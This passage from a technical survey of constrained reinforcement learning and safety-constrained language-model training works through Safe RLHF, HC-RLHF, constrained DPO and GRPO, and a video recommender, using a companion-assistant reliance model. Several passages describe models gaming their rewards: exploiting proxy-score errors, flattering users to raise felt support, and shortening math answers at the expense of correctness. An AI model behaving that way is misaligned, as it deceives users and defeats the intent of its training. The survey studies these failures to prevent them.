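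They prove that, if some policy can meet every limit with room to spare, the long-run average along each run meets every limit with probability one. The expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks with the step size. In their demonstration on the three-place task, the agent never had a suitable policy in any single ten-step period, but on average it spent one third of its time in $R_1$. An ordinary primal-dual method also met the limits on average, but with larger temporary violations. Its multiplier passed the switching point at around period 382,000, but the policy did not change until around period 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do.

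In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. All 100 runs met all four requirements. The test had no reward to maximise besides the requirements, and these added up to only half of the agent's time, so it provides little evidence about how much reward the method loses when limits are tight.

The guarantee is attractive for a companion assistant because it applies to each run, and a run could be one user's history. Suppose an operator ran the multiplier separately for each user of the two-state model and updated it after periods long enough for her reliant share to settle. Each user would go through the five-row cycle, and her own share would average 0.2. Nobody would be permanently assigned to the permissive policy. However, the operator would have to keep measuring each user's reliance after release, and a biased estimate would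 directly affect how the assistant treats her. The guarantee also applies only over the long run, so it permits a bad month as long as later months make up for it.

### What other methods do at each update

Other methods change the policy step, the multiplier step or the problem itself. All the examples below use the two-state model with a limit of 0.2.

**Trust-region steps.** The best-known form of this approach is constrained policy optimisation. Chen and colleagues trace the approach to work by Achiam and others in 2017. At each update, the method estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It considers only policies close to the current one, where those estimates should be reliable, and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward among those that keep predicted cost within the limit. If none does, it takes a step that lowers the cost. Starting from constant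 guidance, it would allow a little more comfort at each update until the predicted reliant share reached 0.2. The limit therefore holds approximately throughout training, which matters if real users are talking to the intermediate versions.

**Controller-style multipliers.** The multiplier in the basic loop adds up past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. A remedy long used for the same fault in thermostats and cruise controls is to set the multiplier from three quantities: the accumulated excess over the limit, the present excess, and the speed at which the cost is rising. The third lets the penalty grow before the policy breaks the limit. This method helps when a large model's policy changes gradually, but it can't help in the two-state example with exact policy steps, because no value of the multiplier singles out the optimal policy.

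**Penalties and barriers.** A penalty that starts only at the limit behaves differently from a fixed weight. Suppose the designer maximises satisfaction minus $\beta \max(0, \rho - 0.2)$, where $\rho$ is the long-run reliant share. For any $\beta$ above the multiplier of 0.5, the constrained optimum is the unique best result. At $\beta = 0.45$ the penalty is too weak, and the best policy has a reliant share of 33%. The designer therefore has to choose $\beta$ above a multiplier she doesn't know. The previous section's limit on guidance raised the multiplier on reliance to 0.8, so $\beta = 0.6$, which was large enough before, would then have been too small.

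A barrier method adds a term to the objective, such as $0.01 \log(0.2 - \rho)$, which falls without bound as the reliant share $\rho$ approaches the limit of 0.2. With this term, the best policy has a reliant share of 0.18 and satisfaction of 0.79, slightly worse than the optimum. Training must also start inside the limit, so an operator whose current assistant already exceeds it cannot use a barrier.

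The **switching** method has no multiplier. If the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the update improves the reward and ignores the cost. Otherwise it lowers the cost and ignores the reward. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) lists the best-known version, constraint-rectified policy optimisation, as having a proof of global optimality. It returns a policy picked at random from the rounds that met the limits, which is again a kind of mixture.

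Some limits apply to a finite stretch of one user's history, for example at most 20 reliant turns in the next 100. A designer can include the remaining budget in the state and set a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it, so that the assistant becomes more careful as the budget shrinks. However, no policy in the two-state model can guarantee this limit, because a reliant user whom the assistant guides still stays reliant with probability 0.6, and an unlucky run can exceed the budget. A strict budget is better suited to things the assistant fully controls, such as the number of reminders it sends, than to a user's dependence.

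| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | With several limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual loop | The average over rounds approaches the optimum | The last policy may break a limit | One multiplier per limit |
| Controller-style multipliers | No general guarantee beyond the loop's; usually less overshoot | Three settings to tune | One controller per limit, and they can disturb one another |
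| Trust-region steps | Each update approximately meets the limit, given a start inside it | Heavy calculation and accurate estimates | A small joint problem at each update, which may have no solution |
| Penalty above the limit | The exact optimum, if the penalty is large enough | A guess at the size of the multiplier | Every penalty must exceed its own multiplier |
| Barrier | The policy stays inside the limit, given small steps and good estimates | A start inside the limit and some lost reward | Needs room inside all limits at once |
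| Switching | A near-optimal policy among those that met the limits | No progress on reward during repairs | Repairs one limit at a time and may break another |
| Multipliers in the state | Each run meets its average limits in the long run | Measurement continues after release | One more state variable per limit |
| Budget in the state | Each run stays within its total, where that is possible | A running count for each user | One more count per limit |

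These guarantees come from mathematical models. In a large neural network, the policy step is approximate and the cost is estimated, so an operator would still need to test the released policy directly.

### Making the last policy converge

Since 2023 several groups have looked for versions of the primal-dual loop whose last policy is close to optimal, a property called last-iterate convergence. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, argue that guarantees about averages can hold even while individual policies swing. Older proofs about the last policy often showed only that it converges eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Many also required the policy and the multiplier to change at very different speeds, which made the methods hard to tune.

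One proposed alternative rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and pulls the multiplier gently towards zero. The other, called "optimistic", uses a prediction of the next change in the gradient in each update, which damps the oscillation between policy and multiplier. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per round, though the factor depends on the problem.

The two-state model shows why entropy helps. Without it, the best policy changes abruptly at a multiplier of 0.5. With a small entropy bonus of 0.02 per turn, the best policy changes smoothly as the multiplier rises, and at one value the reliant share is exactly 0.2. That policy guides steady users on 99% of turns and reliant users on 35%. Its satisfaction is 0.799, less than 0.001 below the optimum, and it applies the same rule to every user.

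The entropy bonus also solves the monitoring task. When both weights are 1, all policies earn the same reward, so the bonus favors the most random policy, which chooses between its two options with equal probability. That happens to be the exact solution because the requirements are symmetric. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues are still right that no weighted sum of the channels solves the task, because the bonus adds entropy, which isn't one of the channels.

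Lu and colleagues improve on these results for several limits at once. Much of the earlier work assumed that an episode could begin in any state with positive probability. Their proof does not need this assumption, which suits an assistant badly because a conversation never begins in the middle of its fourth week. They measure speed by the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. With one policy update per multiplier change, this number grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. Solving the policy step almost fully each time reduces the growth to $1/\varepsilon^{2}$. Cutting the error tenfold would therefore take about 3,200 times as many updates in the simpler version and 100 times as many in the fuller one. In small tests, their method converged without oscillation and faster than five earlier methods. They have not yet tested it on large control problems.

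Proofs for the flexible policies that large systems use need stronger assumptions. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a broad class of these policies, and the number of samples needed grows no faster than about $1/\varepsilon^{4}$. Lu and colleagues note that this result covers only one limit and relies on a technical condition that fails for a common type of policy. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) handles several limits and regularises only the multipliers, but according to Lu and colleagues, its convergence speed depends on constants that may be unbounded. None of these theorems covers a language model talking to people over months.

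### How much data the limits require

Convergence results give the number of updates a learner needs. Other work estimates how many observations of user behaviour it needs, which depends on how strictly the limits must hold. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which lets the policy miss the limits by a small margin, from strict feasibility, which allows no violation. Both require only a nearly optimal reward, and even strict feasibility applies to limits on averages.

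Buckley and colleagues give bounds for $K$ limits, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{K\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{K^3\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}.$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The margin $\zeta$ is the largest amount by which a single policy can stay within all the limits at once. A learner achieves strict feasibility by aiming at slightly tighter limits than the real ones, so that estimation errors don't make the policy exceed the real limits. In the two-state model, aiming for 0.19 instead of 0.20 lowers satisfaction by only 0.005. Tightening the limits requires a positive $\zeta$, and the smaller $\zeta$ is, the more precise the estimates must be.

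Dividing the strict bound by the relaxed one gives $K^2/m^2$, where $m = (1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the margin per turn. With only the reliance limit of 0.2, constant guidance reaches 0.111, so the margin is 0.089 and the ratio is about 127. Adding the limit of 0.8 on guidance leaves a joint margin of 0.017 and raises the ratio to 14,400, mostly because the margin is smaller. A team that adds well-being limits one by one could therefore make strict compliance very hard to learn long before the limits become impossible to satisfy together.

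These are upper bounds, and the cubic growth in $K$ may be an artifact of the proof. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier strict bound, by Bai and others in 2022, that grows only in proportion to $K$ but contains $(1-\gamma)^6$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^5$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the newer bound is smaller when there are fewer than ten limits. The $1/\zeta^2$ dependence on the margin looks more robust, since it appears in both bounds, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has it too for long-run averages without discounting.

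Buckley and colleagues also assume a generative model, which lets the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state, any number of times. For an assistant, this would require a simulator of users. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops that assumption and lets the agent learn from ordinary episodes, each $H$ steps long. With one limit and relaxed feasibility, its algorithm needs on the order of $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best possible rate for a problem with no limit. Strict feasibility again adds a factor that grows as the margin shrinks.

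Even the smaller of these requirements is large. With two states, two actions, 30 turns per episode and a permitted error of 0.05 per turn, the formula gives 48,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it gives 120 million. Practical systems need fewer episodes because they generalise across similar states, which these bounds don't cover. The algorithm of Buckley and colleagues also returns a mixture, so even its strict guarantee holds only on average over the random draw.

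## Language models trained under limits

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University ran the primal-dual loop on a language model, with helpfulness as the reward and a limit on harmful content. They believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Their model, Alpaca-7B, is far behind current assistants, but most of the later papers in this section build on their design or criticise it.

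### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and each person has to weigh help against harm privately. To separate the two judgments, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation and self-harm, and then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. People agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

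The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. A second network, the cost model, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe marks together. For a pair of answers in which $y_w$ is the more harmful, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, so that zero marks the boundary. On test data the cost model put 96% of answers on the correct side in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

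Dai and colleagues wanted a per-turn limit that kept the cost of every reply at or below zero. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. Single replies could therefore still be harmful.

The multiplier is updated as in the previous section, except that the update applies to its logarithm, which keeps it positive. The policy update divides the combined reward and cost terms by $1+\lambda$, so the two have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, and the cost has 80% of the weight at $\lambda = 4$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same procedure for models that also take images as input.

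After three rounds, the share of replies to the team's evaluation prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model higher than Alpaca-7B on both goals, with rating gaps equivalent to preferring it in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These figures reflect the whole pipeline, including fresh labels in every round and, from the second round, new prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful replies. A tenth of those prompts went into the evaluation set, so the test included some of the same kinds of attack as the training.

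A separate experiment better isolates the effect of adjusting the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a fixed weight times the cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained with weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 did too poorly on one goal. Those trained with weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the model trained with the adjusted multiplier.

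### Why one reply is a one-step problem

Safe RLHF, like ordinary RLHF, treats each reply as a complete episode, so its training problem is a single-step CMDP. This is enough for harm that is visible in the reply, such as instructions for a crime. Dai and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

The two-state companion model shows that training in this setting can miss a slow harm, because it does not connect a reply with the user's later reliance. Suppose half of the training prompts come from reliant users and, as before, each turn with a reliant user costs 1. The average cost is then 0.5 whatever the assistant replies, so with a limit of 0.2 the multiplier rises without end. In Safe RLHF's version, the division by $1+\lambda$ would also shrink the satisfaction reward towards zero, and the assistant would eventually stop learning from it. If only a tenth of the prompts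 came from reliant users, the multiplier would fall towards zero and the assistant would learn to comfort everyone.

A designer could set the cost of each reply to its predicted effect. In the model, comforting a steady user would have a cost of 0.2, which is her chance of becoming reliant by the next turn, and guiding her would have a cost of 0.05. A real cost model could learn such predictions only from data that follow users over time, which researchers have rarely collected. The predictions would also cover only the next turn, and the mix of steady and reliant users in the dataset would reflect the old assistant's behaviour.

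If the prompt includes the conversation history, a cost model can account for patterns already visible there. It could learn that "they're probably just busy" is a worse reply to a fifth request for reassurance than to the first. But training would still not credit an earlier reply for preventing the fifth request.

### A test before release

Safe RLHF pushes the average cost towards its limit but does not check whether the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a check with a known error rate. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside part of the prompts before training. It trains a candidate model on the rest, measures the cost of the candidate's replies to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average,

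$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ measured costs. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen error rate $\delta$. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the measured mean is −0.1, the standard deviation is 3 and $\delta$ is 10%. With 4,000 test replies the bound is −0.04 and the model passes. With 1,000 replies the bound is +0.02 and the same model fails, because the sample is too small to rule out a violation.

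A candidate that only just met the limit in training would often fail this test. HC-RLHF therefore makes the limit stricter during training by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This margin also allows for the chance that a version of the model looks safe by luck, since training compares many versions on the same prompts. The margin depends on two scaling factors, set to 4 and 2 because those values worked well.

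In 30 trials with the small model Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta = 10\%$, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result fits the guarantee. But because the test never had to reject a candidate, the trials do not measure how well it rejects unsafe ones. A second experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, tested five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, with a single training run for each.

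HC-RLHF also did better on helpfulness, with GPT-4 preferring its replies on 55 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. This is odd because the two methods used the same reward and cost models, and a stricter limit can't raise the best attainable reward. Either the Safe RLHF run stopped short of its own optimum or GPT-4 judged helpfulness differently from the reward model, and neither would make the stricter limit the cause.

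The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the reserved ones. Chittepu and colleagues point out that language shifts and that people rephrase requests to avoid detection. The cost model is another weakness. HC-RLHF drops the two loss terms that used the safe or unsafe marks and trains the model only on rankings. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the rankings unchanged, so the rankings do not determine where zero lies. A limit of zero may therefore not separate harmful replies from harmless ones, however carefully the algorithm tests it.

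### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make the opposite change and train the cost model only on safe or unsafe marks, because they argue that rankings can overwhelm the marks. Five answers to a prompt yield ten pairs to rank but only five marks, and the imbalance grows with more answers. Even if all five answers are safe, the rankings push up the cost of the least safe one, and Pandit and colleagues construct a small example in which that answer is scored as unsafe.

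They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character in a jailbreak scene might pick a lock, and the assistant suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's model scored this reply 0.80, on the unsafe side, while their own classifier scored it 0.05. They report that the classifier matches human safety judgements about 92% of the time. The same fault would matter for well-being channels, because a sycophancy score that reacts to warm phrases could penalise deserved praise and miss flattery in a neutral tone.

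Their other change replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed weight $\lambda$ on any excess over the limit, which is the penalty method described in the previous section. Their theorem bounds the excess at $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\varepsilon$. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can match it only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty. When rewards run from zero to the maximum, the extra reward is at most that maximum, so the excess is at most the maximum divided by $\lambda$.

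In easy cases, the bound calls for a much larger weight than necessary. Satisfaction in the two-state model is at most 1, so the theorem requires a weight of 100 to guarantee an excess below 0.01, although any weight above 0.5 meets the limit exactly. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and report tests in which it kept safety high, but at that weight the theorem gives only a loose bound on the excess.

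Human evaluators preferred the paper's model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the paper, the method enforces safety on average rather than for each reply, because a worst-case limit over all possible replies would make training brittle.

### Cheaper ways to apply the limit

Safe RLHF trains three networks: the reward model, the cost model and the assistant. Two later methods reduce this work by using a formula for the best policy. If $\beta$ is the strength of RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy for a fixed multiplier is

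$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy starts from the original model's habits and gives more probability to replies with a high reward and a low cost.

The formula also applies to the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried. Suppose the starting model gives equal probability to two replies. The riskier one has reward 1 and cost 1, the safer one has reward 0.5 and cost 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without the drift penalty, the best policy switches from always choosing the riskier reply to never choosing it as the weight on cost passes 0.5, a jump like the one in the two-state model. With the penalty, the probability of the riskier reply falls gradually, from 27% at a weight of 0.6 to about 20% at 0.64 and 12% at 0.7.

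A fixed weight can therefore reproduce the constrained optimum here, if the designer knows the weight. The drift penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus in the previous section. The experiment in *Safe RLHF* tested no weight between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5, and in the example a much smaller change in the weight more than halves the share of risky replies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the right weight is hard to guess, but weak evidence that no fixed weight would have worked.

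Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, use the formula to avoid training separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They first train a model $\pi_r$ on helpfulness pairs alone. Comparing the formula for $\pi_r$, which has no cost term, with the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives

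$$\lambda\,\big(c(y) - c(y')\big) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_\lambda(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y')}{\pi_\lambda(y')}\right]$$

for any two answers to the same prompt. The reward and the normalising terms have cancelled. The difference in cost between two answers thus determines how much less likely the final model should make the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a multiplier of 0.5 and a cost gap of 0.4, the odds of the worse answer fall by a factor of about 7.4. The second stage trains the final model to match people's harm rankings through this relation, and repeats the training as the multiplier changes.

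Du and colleagues' method needs two trained models instead of three, or one if a suitable helpful model already exists. An earlier DPO method by Wachi and others in 2024 also needed two, but the designer had to know the right multiplier in advance. Du and colleagues report that on safety and truthfulness data their method performs about as well as the stronger of Wachi's two versions, which has no theoretical guarantee. They too replace the limit on every reply with a looser limit on the average.

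*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents the other method, LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and applies the limit while the model generates a reply. LARA samples several replies from the model to each of a small set of calibration prompts, then uses these samples to predict the average cost for any multiplier. Because this cost never increases as the multiplier rises, a simple search finds the multiplier at which the cost equals the limit.

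The operator then uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose among replies. In the version that performed best, the model writes several complete replies and the system sends the one with the highest score. If one candidate has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 0.5 and another has 1.4 and −0.5, the first scores higher at $\lambda = 0.5$ and the second at $\lambda = 1$. Chittepu and colleagues report that this version performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. They describe the calibration as exact only for choices between whole replies. The same multiplier is a reasonable guess when a system steers the text word by word.

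Even for whole replies, an operator would need to measure the result. The formula describes a random choice that favours high scores, but the system always sends the highest-scoring of a finite number of replies, so the average cost can differ. The calibration prompts may also differ from what users ask. The method is attractive for a consumer assistant because a team could tighten a limit, or set a different one for another group of users, without retraining the model. However, the method can only choose among replies that the frozen model produces, so if that model almost never suggests calling a friend, better scoring won't make the suggestion appear.

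### Limits on several rewards

The methods so far each limit a single channel, but well-being would need several. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limited each component of a composite reward. A learned or hand-made score is only a proxy for quality. As training raises the score, real quality usually improves at first, then declines once the model starts exploiting the score's errors. The researchers set each limit near the level where further gains stop helping, which they called the proxy point, and let the multipliers adjust during training.

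*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find this point when there is one learned reward. The researchers trained models to maximise the reward with no drift penalty and compared the results with a "gold" model that stood in for true quality. They repeated this several times and kept the most conservative estimate. The constrained training then aims to reach the chosen reward while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model.

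This suggests that limits could be useful for channels that are good in moderation, such as felt support. An assistant that maximizes felt support may do so through flattery, a risk discussed in the later section on the withdrawn ChatGPT update. A designer could instead raise felt support only to a set level. To find that level, she would need a trusted measure of longer-run well-being to serve as the gold model.

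### Yes-or-no costs and effective weights

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses costs that are 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. The average cost is then the rate of that behaviour, so a limit of 0.01 means that it may occur in at most 1% of cases. This gives the limit a plain meaning for users and regulators, which an average cost of −3 would lack. For an assistant, the cost might be 1 when a reply endorses a claim the evidence doesn't support.

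Some methods for training language models under limits build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

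With several channels, a designer has to decide whether to add the channels up before this normalisation or after it. Suppose she adds them first. The score of reply $i$ is $S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \sum_k \lambda_k C_{k,i}$, and its advantage is $(S_i - \bar{S})/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined scores. Let $Z_{R,i} = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$ be the reward measured in its own standard deviations, and define $Z_{k,i}$ in the same way for each cost. Substituting these gives

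$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\, Z_{R,i} \;-\; \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\, Z_{k,i}.$$

If the designer adds the channels and then normalises the sum, each normalised channel's weight is its nominal weight multiplied by the channel's standard deviation and divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Girgis and colleagues call this the effective weight. They recommend normalising each channel before adding them, so that the weights on the normalised channels are $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_k$.

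A flag that fires on 1% of replies has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 0.1. It counts about a tenth as much as a reward with the same nominal weight and a standard deviation of 1. This would affect rare but serious behaviours most.

The figure of a tenth treats all replies as one group, whereas GRPO calculates standard deviations within each group. With eight replies per group, 92% of groups would contain no flagged reply, and the flag would have no influence there under either method. In a group with exactly one flagged reply, the flag's standard deviation is 0.33, so it counts a third as much as the reward. But if the eight replies earn almost the same reward, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the flag counts more than six times as much as its nominal weight suggests.

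Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the weights are meant to represent. In the two-state model, a multiplier was the amount of satisfaction needed to offset one unit of reliance. Adding first preserves this trade-off within each group, because normalisation divides the whole sum by one number. Normalising first removes both the units and the size of each effect. Suppose only one of the eight replies in a group flatters the user, and it alone triggers the flag and earns a higher rating. With equal weights, normalising first makes the rating and the flag cancel exactly, whether the rating rose by 0.1 or by 1.5. Adding first would discourage the flattering reply if the rating rose by 0.1 and encourage it if the rating rose by 1.5.

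Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising each channel first does not exactly preserve the original constrained problem, but they argue that it lets the multipliers control training more reliably. When the channels are added before normalising, every multiplier also affects the shared divisor $\sigma_S$. This changes how much each group counts in the update and, through that, the balance among the other channels.

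An adjusting multiplier can partly correct a weight that is too low, because it keeps rising until the behaviour becomes rare enough. A fixed weight doesn't adjust, so if a team gives a sycophancy flag the same fixed weight as user ratings, the flag could have much less influence than the team intended.

### Results in a gridworld, driving and mathematics

None of the experiments by Girgis and colleagues concerns well-being. In the simplest one, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of failure. Adding the channels before normalising them brought both failure rates almost to zero early in training, and they stayed there. Normalising first made training more stable and let the rates rise towards their limits, which left the agent more room to pursue the goal. In a related test with fixed weights,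 adding first made the agent avoid lava almost completely even at a nominal weight of 0.01, so the flag had too much influence, the opposite of what happened in the 1% example.

Rare behaviours are also hard to limit because a batch may contain no examples of them. Each update in the gridworld used 64 episodes. At a true failure rate of 1%, more than half of these batches contain no failure, and the multiplier then falls even if the agent is exactly at its limit. A limit on something rarer, such as a poor reply to a message about suicide, would need much larger batches or a training set with many more such messages.

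In the driving experiment, a three-billion-parameter model planned a car's path in recorded and synthetic scenes. The limits required it to avoid collisions, keep to the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99% of cases. On the recorded scenes, the starting model scored 0.651 overall. Four versions trained with fixed weights did worse, scoring between 0.445 and 0.623. With adjusting multipliers, the score was 0.743 when the channels were added before being normalised, and 0.774 when they were normalised first. On the harder synthetic scenes, an older constrained method that also trains a value model scored 0.536, slightly above the best GRPO version's 0.516.

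The better GRPO version still missed its targets. On real scenes it avoided collisions in 95.7% of cases and kept to the drivable area in 92.8%, and it made less progress along the route than the starting model. When the channels were added before normalising, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, yet compliance reached only 88.7%. The weights in this method always add up to one, so a single limit can take nearly all the weight. If that happens and the behaviour still exceeds the limit, the limit may be infeasible or the multiplier may not be having its intended effect. The driving results suggest the second explanation, since compliance was higher when the channels were normalised first.

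The mathematics experiment shows how one objective can undermine another. The models solved school word problems and were rewarded for short answers, subject to limits on correctness and two requirements for the form of the answer. The comparison included GDPO, a 2026 method that also normalises each channel separately and can withhold one reward until another score passes a threshold. The table shows the share of correct answers for models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

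| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Average length at 7B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older constrained method with a value model | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, channels added first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, channels normalised first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |

At the largest size, two methods produced very short answers and got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Writing less is easier to learn than reasoning better, and these models learned to write less at the expense of their reasoning. Both versions of Constrained GRPO had a limit on correctness, so having a limit was not enough to prevent this. The limit worked much better when its multiplier acted on a separately normalised channel.

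An assistant could show the same pattern, with making the user feel supported as the easy goal and preserving the user's independence as the hard one. Applying the method there would take more than changing the scores, because GRPO needs several outcomes from the same starting point. Those are easy to generate when each outcome is an answer to a word problem. But to compare eight ways of treating a lonely user over a month, a developer would have to start eight times with the same user in the same state. That is possible only with a simulated user, so the limit would apply to dependence as the simulation models it.

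## A video app that ran a constrained recommender

Video apps have enough users and frequent enough feedback to compare ways of treating real users. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, formulated its recommendation problem as a CMDP and tested a solution on live traffic. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* and report that the company fully launched it. The system's constraints concern likes and shares, not well-being, but it shows what happens to a CMDP when it is built into a mass consumer product.

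### A session as a constrained problem

A session begins when a user opens the app and ends when she leaves it. At each step the app recommends a video, and she watches for a while and may like, share or comment on it. The state contains the videos she has recently seen, her responses to them, details such as her device and location, and features of the candidate videos. In the live system, the action is a list of numbers that represents her predicted taste for different topics. The app compares this list with a similar one for each candidate and shows the best match.

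The objective is total watch time, which Cai and colleagues chose because it is closely related to how many people use the app each day. Other responses, such as likes, follows, comments and shares, have minimum levels:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_1^\pi(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[V_i^\pi(s)\big] \ge C_i, \qquad i = 2, \dots, m,$$

where $V_1$ is the discounted total of watch time and $V_i$ that of response $i$. These are average limits. Because the session ends when the user leaves, the model leaves out everything that happens afterwards, including lost sleep.

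### Why Kuaishou did not add the signals together

The usual approach would be to add up the signals with weights and train one value model, a network that predicts the future total from the present state. Cai and colleagues object that one model has only one discount factor, while a designer may want to look further ahead for some signals than for others. They also object that watch time dominates the sum, because every video produces some, while a user may go through dozens without liking or sharing any. They trained joint and separate value models on a day of data with the same discount factor. The separate models' predictions correlated better with the actual totals, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. The differences are small, though the researchers treat 0.1% as significant.

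They also rejected a search over multipliers, because each combination needs a long training run. With four constraints and five candidate values for each, a full search would take 625 runs. A primal-dual loop avoids this search, but they think it scales poorly to several constraints. The original version of their main comparison method, reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), adjusts its multiplier, but they describe such methods as using "pre-specified" multipliers. Their experiments may therefore compare the new method with fixed weights.

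### The two stages

In the first stage, the developers train a separate policy for each auxiliary signal, such as one that only tries to earn likes. In the second, they train the main policy on watch time while keeping it close to the specialised ones:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A_1(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) \le \epsilon_i, \qquad i = 2, \dots, m.$$

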